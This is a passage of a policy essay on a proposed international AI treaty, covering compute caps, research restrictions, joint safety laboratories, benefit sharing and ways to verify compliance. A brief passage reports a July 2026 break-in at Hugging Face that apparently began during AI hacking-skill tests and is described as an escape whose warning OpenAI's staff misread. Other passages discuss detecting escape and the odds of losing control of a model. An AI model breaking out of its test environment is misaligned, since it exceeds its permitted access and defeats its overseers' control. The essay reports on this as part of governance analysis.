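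Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on a question. In an online forum, Tan objects that PauseAI's plan comes from a time when companies made progress with bigger training runs. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each and pick the best. That is far below any training threshold, and it doesn't count toward one anyway because the weights stay the same.

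Aguirre would therefore put hard caps on the compute used to run models as well as to train them, partly to stop AI systems from working too fast. He suggests building the limits into the chips. But chips do the same amount of computing whether a thousand people each ask one question or one person sets a thousand copies of a model to work on a single task. A cap low enough to prevent one person from running the thousand copies could easily interrupt service to the thousand people.

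Developers could use the old models that the MIRI draft leaves in use to train new ones through distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's answers. For example, a developer could have an old model write 200 billion tokens of worked solutions and train a model with 8 billion parameters on them. The training would take 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the level where approval begins, because the formula leaves out all the compute that went into the old model. If the treaty also counted the compute used to write the solutions, a run like this would usually need approval. The new model could be far better than the thresholds were meant to allow, and small enough to run on a single computer.

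### Frequent revision and capability tests

*Urging an International AI Treaty* gives the most common answer to these objections, which is to keep lowering the thresholds. The Miotti-Wasil draft requires a review in Geneva at least once a year. It mentions better prompting (ways of wording a request) as a reason to lower the thresholds, so its drafters considered more than training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, think revisions may be needed every couple of months.

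The interval between reviews matters less if progress is steady, because drafters could allow for the expected gain by setting the cap a little lower. At a threefold yearly gain, a run at the limit becomes three times as effective between annual reviews, but only 1.2 times as effective between reviews two months apart. Sudden advances are harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body would probably learn of such an invention only after somebody had used it.

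Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would evaluate models in a monitored range of 10²² to 10²⁴ training FLOP and could see whether new models were better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. If they were, efficiency would have improved despite the treaty, and the thresholds would have to come down.

Capability could serve as a second trigger, as in PauseAI's rule for models expected to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI also covers models with more than 10¹² parameters, but this adds little because parameter count mostly rises with compute. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate by capability, and they use compute only because nobody can confidently predict capability before training.

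A treaty can still combine the two kinds of rule by using them at different times. Who has to ask for permission would depend on the compute estimate, and the run could continue only if the model's checkpoints passed tests. If an evaluator found at the halfway point that a model could plan a cyberattack, the developer could stop before the model got better at it. This arrangement would help only with runs large enough for inspectors to notice, and it would have all the weaknesses of current tests. It is still better than either rule alone, because a wrong estimate of efficiency would no longer determine the outcome by itself.

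### Restrictions on research

Neither revision nor testing would stop efficiency from improving. The MIRI draft tries to slow the improvement at its source. Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or drastically cut the compute needed
- ways to train a model on scattered computers or to evade the thresholds
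- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty body would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and ban prohibited research. They could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or help people in other countries do it. Research for particular purposes, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

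Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception: steady gains in efficiency, sudden gains that come without warning, and the chance that a different approach to AI would need far less compute. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to hold capabilities down for decades, but for a pause of three or four years, a low cap on training compute might be enough without any limits on research.

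The related treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is much broader. It restricts all research into types of AI other than machine learning. Its efficiency rule also extends to deploying and using AI, so it would cover an engineer who changed a chatbot's training so that it used half the electricity to answer. The later version by Scher and colleagues might not cover her, since her work would hardly bring superintelligence closer.

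The main objection is that these rules would restrict scientific freedom, and the exception for specific applications offers less protection than it appears to. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, which is a specific application, and nobody could have known that the design would lead to ChatGPT. Officials applying Article VIII at the time would have approved the work. After learning from this mistake, they might refuse anything similar, including methods that would only have improved translation.

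Scher and colleagues point to earlier restrictions. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether such secrecy violates free speech. A similar law on AI would face the same unanswered question. American export rules also treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, when the government relaxed them. Cryptography now protects online payments, so this precedent also shows that restricting research can hold back useful technology.

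At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous organisms. A laboratory could easily recognise the experiments covered by the agreement. AI researchers would find it much harder to say in advance which experiment will make training more efficient.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. Thousands of chips are hard to hide, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small model, so inspectors would have to watch people instead. Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Each state would also set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise violations.

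The number of people affected depends on whom inspectors choose to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and several million or even tens of millions know the basics. Watching a few hundred experts seems possible, though it would be unpleasant for them and would miss an unknown student with a good idea.

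The approved list of techniques gives inspectors a less intrusive way to find violations. If a company asked to train a medium-sized model with a new method, that method may have come from forbidden research. But a government that secretly supported such research would be unlikely to show the result to foreign inspectors.

Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law because they want ordinary careers, and they suggest starting with funding and publication. They also cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to do something else would cost little compared with a data centre and would probably cause less resentment than penalties.

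PauseAI's narrower proposal is to consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improving chips. A limit on publishing would be easier to check, since anyone can read what researchers publish. But the leading companies could still improve their methods in private, and they already keep many of their best ones secret.

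## A joint laboratory and shared access to safe models

Limits on compute and research would constrain every state that has a frontier project or hopes to start one. The joint laboratory and safe APIs proposed in the 2023 treaty letter would give these states something in return. Brazil, for example, would promise not to build a frontier model, and in exchange its scientists could work at the laboratory and its hospitals and companies could use models that stay within safe limits.

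*Urging an International AI Treaty* makes only part of this bargain explicit, by offering safe APIs as a way to weaken the incentives to race. Scholefield and colleagues include both joint research and shared benefits among the incentives that could attract states to a treaty. But the bargain is uneven, because Brazil would give up a project it might never have started, while the United States and China would have to restrain companies that already lead the field. The models they received in return would be no better than their own, so each would gain mainly from the other stopping too.

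### An open laboratory modelled on CERN

In the simplest design, member states would jointly fund a laboratory open to scientists from all of them, who would publish their findings. The scientists would mostly build research tools and test models, although the signatories also want the laboratory to be a platform for "safe AI development".

According to Chatham House, a British think tank, a CERN-like body for AI safety research would need its own data centres and powerful computers, as well as lasting funding. It would also need a place for researchers to exchange results openly, and staff to manage relations with governments and commercial laboratories.

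*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar "AI Safety Project", with CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, as precedents. Researchers would get computing resources and access to advanced models. CERN owns its accelerator, but the strongest AI models belong to companies, so a joint laboratory would depend on their goodwill for access unless the treaty obliged them to cooperate.

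*Article III* of If Anyone Builds It's treaty text, which is related to the MIRI draft, describes one possible way to pay for such research. States would fund the treaty body's regular budget on a scale derived from the UN's, and could add voluntary contributions for safety research and beneficial uses of safe AI. States can easily withdraw voluntary contributions, so a laboratory that relied on them could struggle to plan ahead.

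A common objection to modelling the laboratory on CERN is that CERN's physics had little military value. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and its members lose little by this. A laboratory that published a better way to train models would make it available to every army. Supporters can reply that the laboratory should choose its subjects carefully. For example, the United States and China could share methods for detecting when a system might escape control, because each would be safer if the other's systems were less likely to do so.

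But safety research can also make AI more capable. A laboratory might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model that is easier to understand. Somebody else could then apply the method to the largest models and make them much more capable. An open laboratory would therefore have to keep some results secret.

### TAISC's Joint AI Safety Laboratory

TAISC would reserve the range between its two compute thresholds for the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which could then train a model with 250 times as much compute as anyone else's.

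The laboratory might be fairly cheap, because it would face no competitors and could not exceed the upper threshold. Reaching that threshold in 72 days would take 10,000 H100 chips, which would cost around $310 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, not counting buildings, electricity and staff. By contrast, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028.

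Scholefield and colleagues describe the powers of TAISC's laboratory and its work on alignment, but not who would pay for it, who could work there or who would see the results. Access to the results would probably cause the most trouble, because every party would have given up training models in this range and might demand a copy of the weights. If a hundred governments had copies, a leak would be very likely. The laboratory could instead keep the weights and let members use its models through an API, which would combine the letter's second and third components.

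GPT-4 would have fitted just below the upper limit, which would permit much stronger models later if nobody lowered it.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much more closed institution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train models above a compute threshold, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such training by everyone else. Companies could still build narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection.

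Member states would support MAGIC collectively, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how the states would divide the cost. MAGIC would screen candidates for security risks and conflicts of interest, then choose staff for their expertise while trying to represent many countries. The staff would work in separate groups on computers isolated from the internet, and the laboratory would monitor their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a location because it is stable, technically advanced and on good terms with both the United States and China.

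Unlike TAISC's laboratory, MAGIC would have no fixed upper limit on what it could build. Its work would proceed in stages:

1. Researchers start with models at the level of GPT-4 and redesign them so that people can understand them and limit what they do.
2. They try to prove that the redesigned models are safe without making them more capable.
3. If they succeed, they slowly move to more capable models. If they fail, they stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

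MAGIC would first build narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and move on to general-purpose systems later. It might use the narrow systems to look for a cure for cancer and, after safety checks, give the results to all members at little or no cost.

Members would see much less of the research itself. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues expect many states to join the moratorium but few to take part in the most advanced work. A member could therefore help fund the laboratory without any of its citizens being able to see the most important work done there.

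Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single secretive laboratory might make slower progress than many independent groups. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure. Some versions of MAGIC would also let outside safety researchers use its computers remotely. The paper does not address whether such a plan is politically feasible.

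### Should the laboratory be exempt?

Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory, so a safety institute could have its work paused just like a company's.

Opponents of an exemption for an international laboratory can argue that if researchers can safely exceed the threshold, states will ask why their own laboratories may not do so. They can add that if nobody knows whether exceeding it is safe, an international laboratory shouldn't do so either, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever it is.

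The best reply is that one careful project is safer than many competing ones. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of losing control of a model. Ten independent projects would have a 9.6% chance of at least one accident. If competition made them careless and doubled the risk of each, that chance would rise to 18.3%. A single laboratory would reduce the chance to 1%, but a complete halt would reduce it to zero for as long as the halt lasted.

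The disagreement is therefore largely about what would happen without the laboratory. Someone who thinks a complete halt could last until researchers solved alignment has little reason to accept the extra 1%. The exemption looks better to someone who expects states to abandon a complete halt, or who thinks alignment researchers need large models to make progress.

MAGIC's strictest safeguard is the required proof of safety, which nobody can provide for today's large neural networks. If its managers took the requirement literally, they might never get past the second stage. If they accepted weaker evidence instead, they would be judging their own work while their careers and budgets depended on the project continuing.

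The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both sides. It began during tests of hacking skills, which a joint safety laboratory would run constantly. MAGIC's physical separation from the internet should make such an escape much harder, but its staff could misread a warning as OpenAI's did.

Governments could also exempt individual projects instead of a whole institution. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies allows exceptions by two-thirds vote, which could cover safety evaluations. A council could refuse the next project more easily than it could close a laboratory with thousands of employees. But the laboratory's staff would have to win a new vote for each large model, and a few hostile governments might block useful research.

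### Secrets and power

Researchers would take home what they learned at the laboratory. Their own governments would have to enforce the non-compete clauses, and a government that wanted a secret programme would be unlikely to prosecute the people best able to run it.

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret for years even though about 130,000 people worked on it. The public did not find out, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. This makes the project a poor precedent for a laboratory that would employ people from rival states.

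If a former employee took the laboratory's knowledge home, their government would still need thousands of chips to train a large model, and inspectors might notice them. This protection would weaken if the stolen knowledge included a way to train with much less compute.

The second worry is that a monopoly would have enormous power. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that controllable general-purpose systems could eventually automate much of the work people now do. They want members to share the profits fairly, but they don't propose voting rules or a formula for dividing the money. *Taking control* (2023), in which Miotti and Wasil also argue for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight". That is hard to reconcile with MAGIC's secrecy, since a parliament can't oversee research its members aren't allowed to see. MAGIC could still give most countries more influence than they have now, when a few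 companies make the decisions.

Governments have considered such a monopoly before. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority was never created.

### Safe APIs

The phrase "estimated safe limits" in the treaty letter could mean that states get either models without dangerous abilities or stronger models whose filters block dangerous requests. The difference would matter if somebody stole the weights, because a thief could remove the filters but couldn't easily add abilities that the model had never learned.

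The letter doesn't specify who would set the limit. It could be the treaty body, the joint laboratory or a group of national safety institutes. Whoever set it would face pressure to raise it, since a model that is too weak won't stop anyone from building a better one, and pressure to lower it, since a model that is too strong may help someone build a weapon.

An example with invented numbers shows how access might affect a country's decision. Suppose a frontier model would be worth $10 billion to the country and cost $6 billion to build, while access to a safe model would be worth $7 billion and cost nothing.

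| Situation | What its own model would add ($ billion) | Gain after the cost of building ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 10 | +4 |
| Reliable access | 3 | −3 |
| Access with a 50% chance of losing it entirely | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Reliable access, but only its own model has military uses worth 5 | 8 | +2 |

Reliable access to safe models removes the country's economic reason to build its own. But if the country thinks it has more than about a 43% chance of losing access, building becomes worthwhile. Access also does little to dissuade a government that mainly wants a model for its armed forces, because no treaty body would offer military abilities through a safe API.

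A guarantee of supply would therefore be as important as the quality of the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mentions a useful precedent, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. The bank stores reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to enrich uranium themselves. A treaty body could similarly run a safe model on its own servers, so that no single government could switch it off. Unlike uranium, the model would soon be out of date if companies elsewhere were still allowed to improve theirs.

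Scher and colleagues would leave current models in use, so many people would keep useful AI without any new institution. The poorest countries would still need computers, electricity and trained people to benefit from it.

### What excluded states would want

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. People call for it partly to promote inclusive growth and partly to give poorer countries more control over their own technology. Access through an API could help with growth, but whoever ran the servers would keep control.

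*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three approaches, which would mean quite different things to a country such as Kenya:

- If richer states shared development resources, Kenya might get chips, data or training for its engineers.
- If they shared access, Kenyan companies could use advanced models built elsewhere.
- If they shared financial benefits, the Kenyan government might receive part of the profits.

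Sharing resources would increase Kenya's independence the most, but it is the hardest option to reconcile with a treaty that limits who may train large models. Sharing money wouldn't directly help anyone build a dangerous model, but governments would have to agree on how much to pay and which profits to count.

Leading states could have selfish reasons to share. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Dennis and her co-authors suggest that sharing may appeal to states that want more of the world market. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an online essay about American policy, looks for benefits the United States could share while most likely keeping its lead. It treats unmonitored access to the best American models as sharing power rather than benefits, though excluded states may well want that power.

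Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* is sceptical for this reason. It warns that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that earlier schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. In medical research, for example, countries that provided genetic resources have usually not received the benefits in return. A treaty could avoid repeating this only if its duties to share were as definite as its limits. The Miotti-Wasil draft does not meet this condition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* speaks of distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but the treaty text only obliges states to work towards this in good faith.

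*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's present course could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and that current governance lacks systematic ways to prevent this. This concern would remain even if states were not racing to develop AI.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI" since 2024

Recent plans for a joint laboratory have very different aims. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, discuss one as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI, which is close to what the signatories of the 2023 treaty letter wanted.

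*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an arrangement intended to serve both safety and the interests of one bloc. The United States and its allies could run a megaproject to train frontier models, while an international agency monitored national rules. This project might end the race between Western companies, but China would have no share in it and might well respond with a megaproject of its own.

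Abecassis and colleagues are much more concerned with sovereignty and competitiveness. They address "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. If these countries use American or Chinese models, the suppliers could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they refuse, their economies and armed forces could fall behind. Safe APIs would not solve this unless the supply were secure. Open-weight models may not solve it either, because security agencies could stop the strongest ones from being published.

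They propose a partnership that would build frontier models for its members, with CERN and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as precedents. They estimate that the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with about 1.1 million for the United States. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculation of training compute, matching the largest training runs of 2025 with the equivalent of 79,000 H100s would take about six months. The five European "gigafactories" planned for 2027, with at least 100,000 AI chips each, could together do it in about a month if their chips were as fast as H100s.

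The gigafactories are the main government plan in this area, and they too are about competitiveness. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced funding for them in February 2025, she called the partnership behind them "akin to a CERN for AI". The gigafactories would give European companies and scientists the means to train very large models, which is almost the opposite of what a treaty limiting such training would do.

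Bengio signed the 2023 treaty letter and also co-wrote the bridge-power blueprint. The two positions are compatible if the partnership builds safer models and would accept a treaty's limits later. Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership's models would be "valuable cards" in future negotiations. A state with a frontier project to give up does have more to bargain with, but it would have spent billions on that project, which would make a strict cap much harder to accept.

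## Checking that states comply

A state that gives up training large models will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. Most proposed verification methods start with AI chips. Inspectors would need to know where the existing chips are, where new ones go and what all of them are computing.

### Declaring existing chips

Once the treaty took effect, each government would make chip owners report what they have. The MIRI draft requires this for any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest sites, which could reach a training limit soonest:

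- on day 1, sites with the capacity of more than 10,000 H100s
- by day 10, those with more than 1,000
- by day 100, those with more than 100
- within two years, every group above 16

Large data centres could stay where they are once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored building, but would still own them and could keep running permitted models.

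A declaration contains only what a government knows and chooses to admit, so inspectors would compare it with manufacturers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding the data centres that house the chips is harder. Epoch has located data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large ones.

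A secret project could easily be hidden among the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not trace to a particular company. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would take 800 H100s, less than 0.02% of that total. Scher and colleagues also think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the buyers would be unlikely to register them voluntarily.

Governments could start collecting declarations at once, since this takes only laws and paperwork. The United States has tried something similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that President Biden's executive order included reporting rules for cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their full rated speed, so the rule would have missed nearly everything the MIRI draft is meant to cover. The order wasn't in force long enough to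 show how well it would work against owners who wanted to cheat.

### Tracking new chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a state might not need a large building. But every site needs chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing and does most of the advanced packaging that joins the chips to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips use.

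Inspectors at these factories could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored site. If they tracked every chip this way, a state could not add to a hidden stock, and the chips already in it would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, in the worst case, governments could halt production altogether because there are so few factories.

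They also argue that chip tracking doesn't stop working at any particular compute cap. A factory record is equally useful whether the chip ends up in a group of 80 or 80,000. However, a low cap makes small losses more serious. If 80 chips are enough for a forbidden training run, one missing delivery could matter. A much lower cap might eventually let a state exceed it with simpler chips made in a secret factory, whereas secretly making today's best chips is not feasible.

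Signal timing could also help to prove where a chip is. Trusted servers would send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This might show that a chip is still in Europe without revealing the building. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so the method depends on how well that key is protected. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined government, so they treat location software as a supplement.

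Export controls are the closest existing system for checking compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check the buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. A treaty body could check chip buyers in the same way, but it would need many more staff than the United States now assigns to the job. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that in July 2026 the agency responsible for export controls was struggling with a small budget and outdated technology.

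### Satellites and power records

A state can look for undeclared data centres in other countries without their permission. Large ones have distinctive cooling equipment, electrical substations and heat that infrared cameras can detect. The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its inspections. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts, the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were verified only by this kind of independent monitoring, which suggests that states find it fairly easy to accept.

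How much satellites could find depends on the compute cap. Suppose that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and needs 1.4 kW, including cooling and other overheads. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip performs:

(4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP per year

Dividing a training limit by this figure gives the number of chips that could reach that limit in a year. The table's last two columns show how useful Scher and colleagues consider each method for international checks on sites of about that size.

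| Training total (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Power | Satellite and aerial images | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.11 MW | Not useful | Very useful |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1.1 MW | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 11 MW | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 110 MW | Very useful | Very useful |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. On the assumptions here, a 10 MW site has about 7,100 chips and could perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Satellites could therefore help greatly to verify a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would be nearly useless for the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the Miotti-Wasil and MIRI drafts. A state could exceed that cap in a little over a year with 80 chips, using less electricity than a large supermarket.

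Even smaller groups of chips could reach the limits given enough time. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and five years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give shorter estimates, a week and two years, because they assume the chips run at close to their full rated speed.

A violator can exceed a lower compute cap in a smaller building, so lower caps are harder to verify by remote sensing and depend more on chip tracking. This complicates any treaty that lowers its cap as algorithms improve.

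Inspectors can estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, much as economists have used energy figures to question China's reported growth. But Ansari notes that inspectors can't tell AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing by electricity use alone, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of only about 150 kW, but power is a better clue for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that they aren't hidden data centres. Electricity companies already keep records of electricity use, but a government hiding a project might also control the company.

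### Routine and challenge inspections

On a routine visit, inspectors would count the chips at a declared site, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras and seals. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The visits would show whether the declared chips were still there, but would reveal nothing about sites that a government had left off its list.

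Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared data centres. The MIRI draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory to settle a question about compliance. Inspectors would usually need a clue first, such as an unexplained heat source or a tip from an employee. Once inside, they could easily recognise a data centre from its server racks and cooling, but getting in might be harder because a government could say, perhaps truthfully, that the building contained military secrets.

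Arms control offers many models for such visits. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Its researchers favour a mixed system for AI with three layers of inspection, but leave open whether the United States and China would agree to one.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A thousand chips look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the chips keep evidence of their own work:

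1. At random moments, software built into the chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip then computes a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and stores it.
2. The developer keeps the copied weights and a full record of the training, including the data and settings.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
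4. The developer produces the matching weights and a training record that explains them. Both sides then test the record, for example by repeating parts of the calculation.

A developer who lied about the training would need a false record that led to the same weights, and Shavit thinks such a record could be made very difficult to produce. A genuine record would show how much compute the developer used and what data it trained the model on.

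Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Shavit imagines a world with 10 million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would occupy about 1,300 of them, and roughly 95% of those would have stored a hash in that time. One random pick therefore has about a 0.012% chance of finding evidence. The chance of missing it in s picks is

(1 − 0.00012)ˢ

This falls to 10% when inspectors check about 19,000 chips every month. That would take about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

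The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the cap. The number of chips to inspect rises in proportion to the world's total and falls in proportion to the size of the forbidden run. With the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, a cap of 10²⁴ and the same speed per chip, the treaty body would need about 4,700 inspectors. Shavit's method also guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash recorded before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors could compensate by aiming to detect runs of half the cap, but that would double their work.

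Shavit presents the design as a set of open problems, not as a system ready for use. One problem is how a chip could tell AI training from other scientific computing. Many chips on the market in 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

Other methods try to infer from outside measurements what computers are being used for. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The computers' owners weren't trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into a single H200, one of Nvidia's newer chips. This laboratory work is a useful start, but a method for verifying a treaty would have to work in data centers with tens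 of thousands of chips.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Chips training a large model constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can still run a chatbot but can't efficiently train a model together. Their example has 128 chips in each group. At the speeds used above, one such group of H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need smaller groups or additional checks.

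Meters inside the chips would be more precise. Ansari describes a design that adds 10,000 small security blocks to a chip, each of which stops working when its computing allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but there is no working prototype. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults. Owners can access them through the chip's software, so they would be poor evidence against a dishonest owner.

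Whatever method they use, inspectors will probably be unable to explain some of a data centre's activity. If a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 97% of the chips' time over a year, the remaining 3% is equivalent to 300 chips running all year, which could perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the time, but under a cap of 10²⁶ they could leave most of it unexplained.

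Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about low caps in monitored buildings, because inspectors there can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut off the power. A complete shutdown works, but if a country's banks and hospitals relied on the same chips, its government would resist a shutdown based on a few unexplained hours.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People still have to buy, install and run a group of 80 chips, and any of those people might report it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on groups of every size down to 16 chips. Governments could create such programmes quickly. Wasil and colleagues point to an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total.

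An AI researcher who blew the whistle on a secret government programme would take a much greater risk than a whistleblower at a bank. Safe passage abroad might matter more to the researcher than money, and it has some precedent in a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for Soviet weapons scientists and others with similar expertise. The researcher's government would probably call such an offer a bribe to betray the country. Small sites also need fewer staff, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect less information to leak from them.

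Regular interviews would reach employees who would never contact a foreign inspector themselves. If inspectors interviewed everyone, nobody would have to attract attention by asking for a meeting. Wasil and colleagues recommend holding the interviews in person, partly because a government could block other ways of communicating. But an interview proves little if the employee is loyal and lies well, or doesn't know what other departments are doing.

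Intelligence agencies already watch rival AI programmes. The MIRI draft would let them share what they find with the treaty body, but it doesn't give that body its own spies. Other countries can't easily check secret intelligence. If American officials said they had found a hidden data centre in China, Brazil would have to decide whether to believe them without knowing their source. A challenge inspection could show whether the claim was true, so the treaty body would need a way to act on a tip without exposing the person who gave it.

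### The conflict between transparency and security

Inspections can harm the state that allows them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and rivals keep arming even though each would prefer an agreement.

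The conflict between verification and secrecy is especially sharp for AI. A satellite can count missile silos without showing how the missiles work, but to verify a limit on training, inspectors have to learn something about the computation itself. If American inspectors counted the chips in a Chinese military data centre, they would learn how much computing power the army had and where to strike in a war, but not whether the army was training a forbidden model. To find that out, they might have to examine its code and data, which could reveal what Chinese intelligence knows and how it got the information. Chinese inspectors at an American company could discover training methods worth billions of dollars, and if they copied the model's weights, they would have the product itself.

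Cryptography may reduce this problem. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without showing it the data. Inspectors might learn that a training run had used 8 × 10²³ FLOP and nothing else. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe how this could work:

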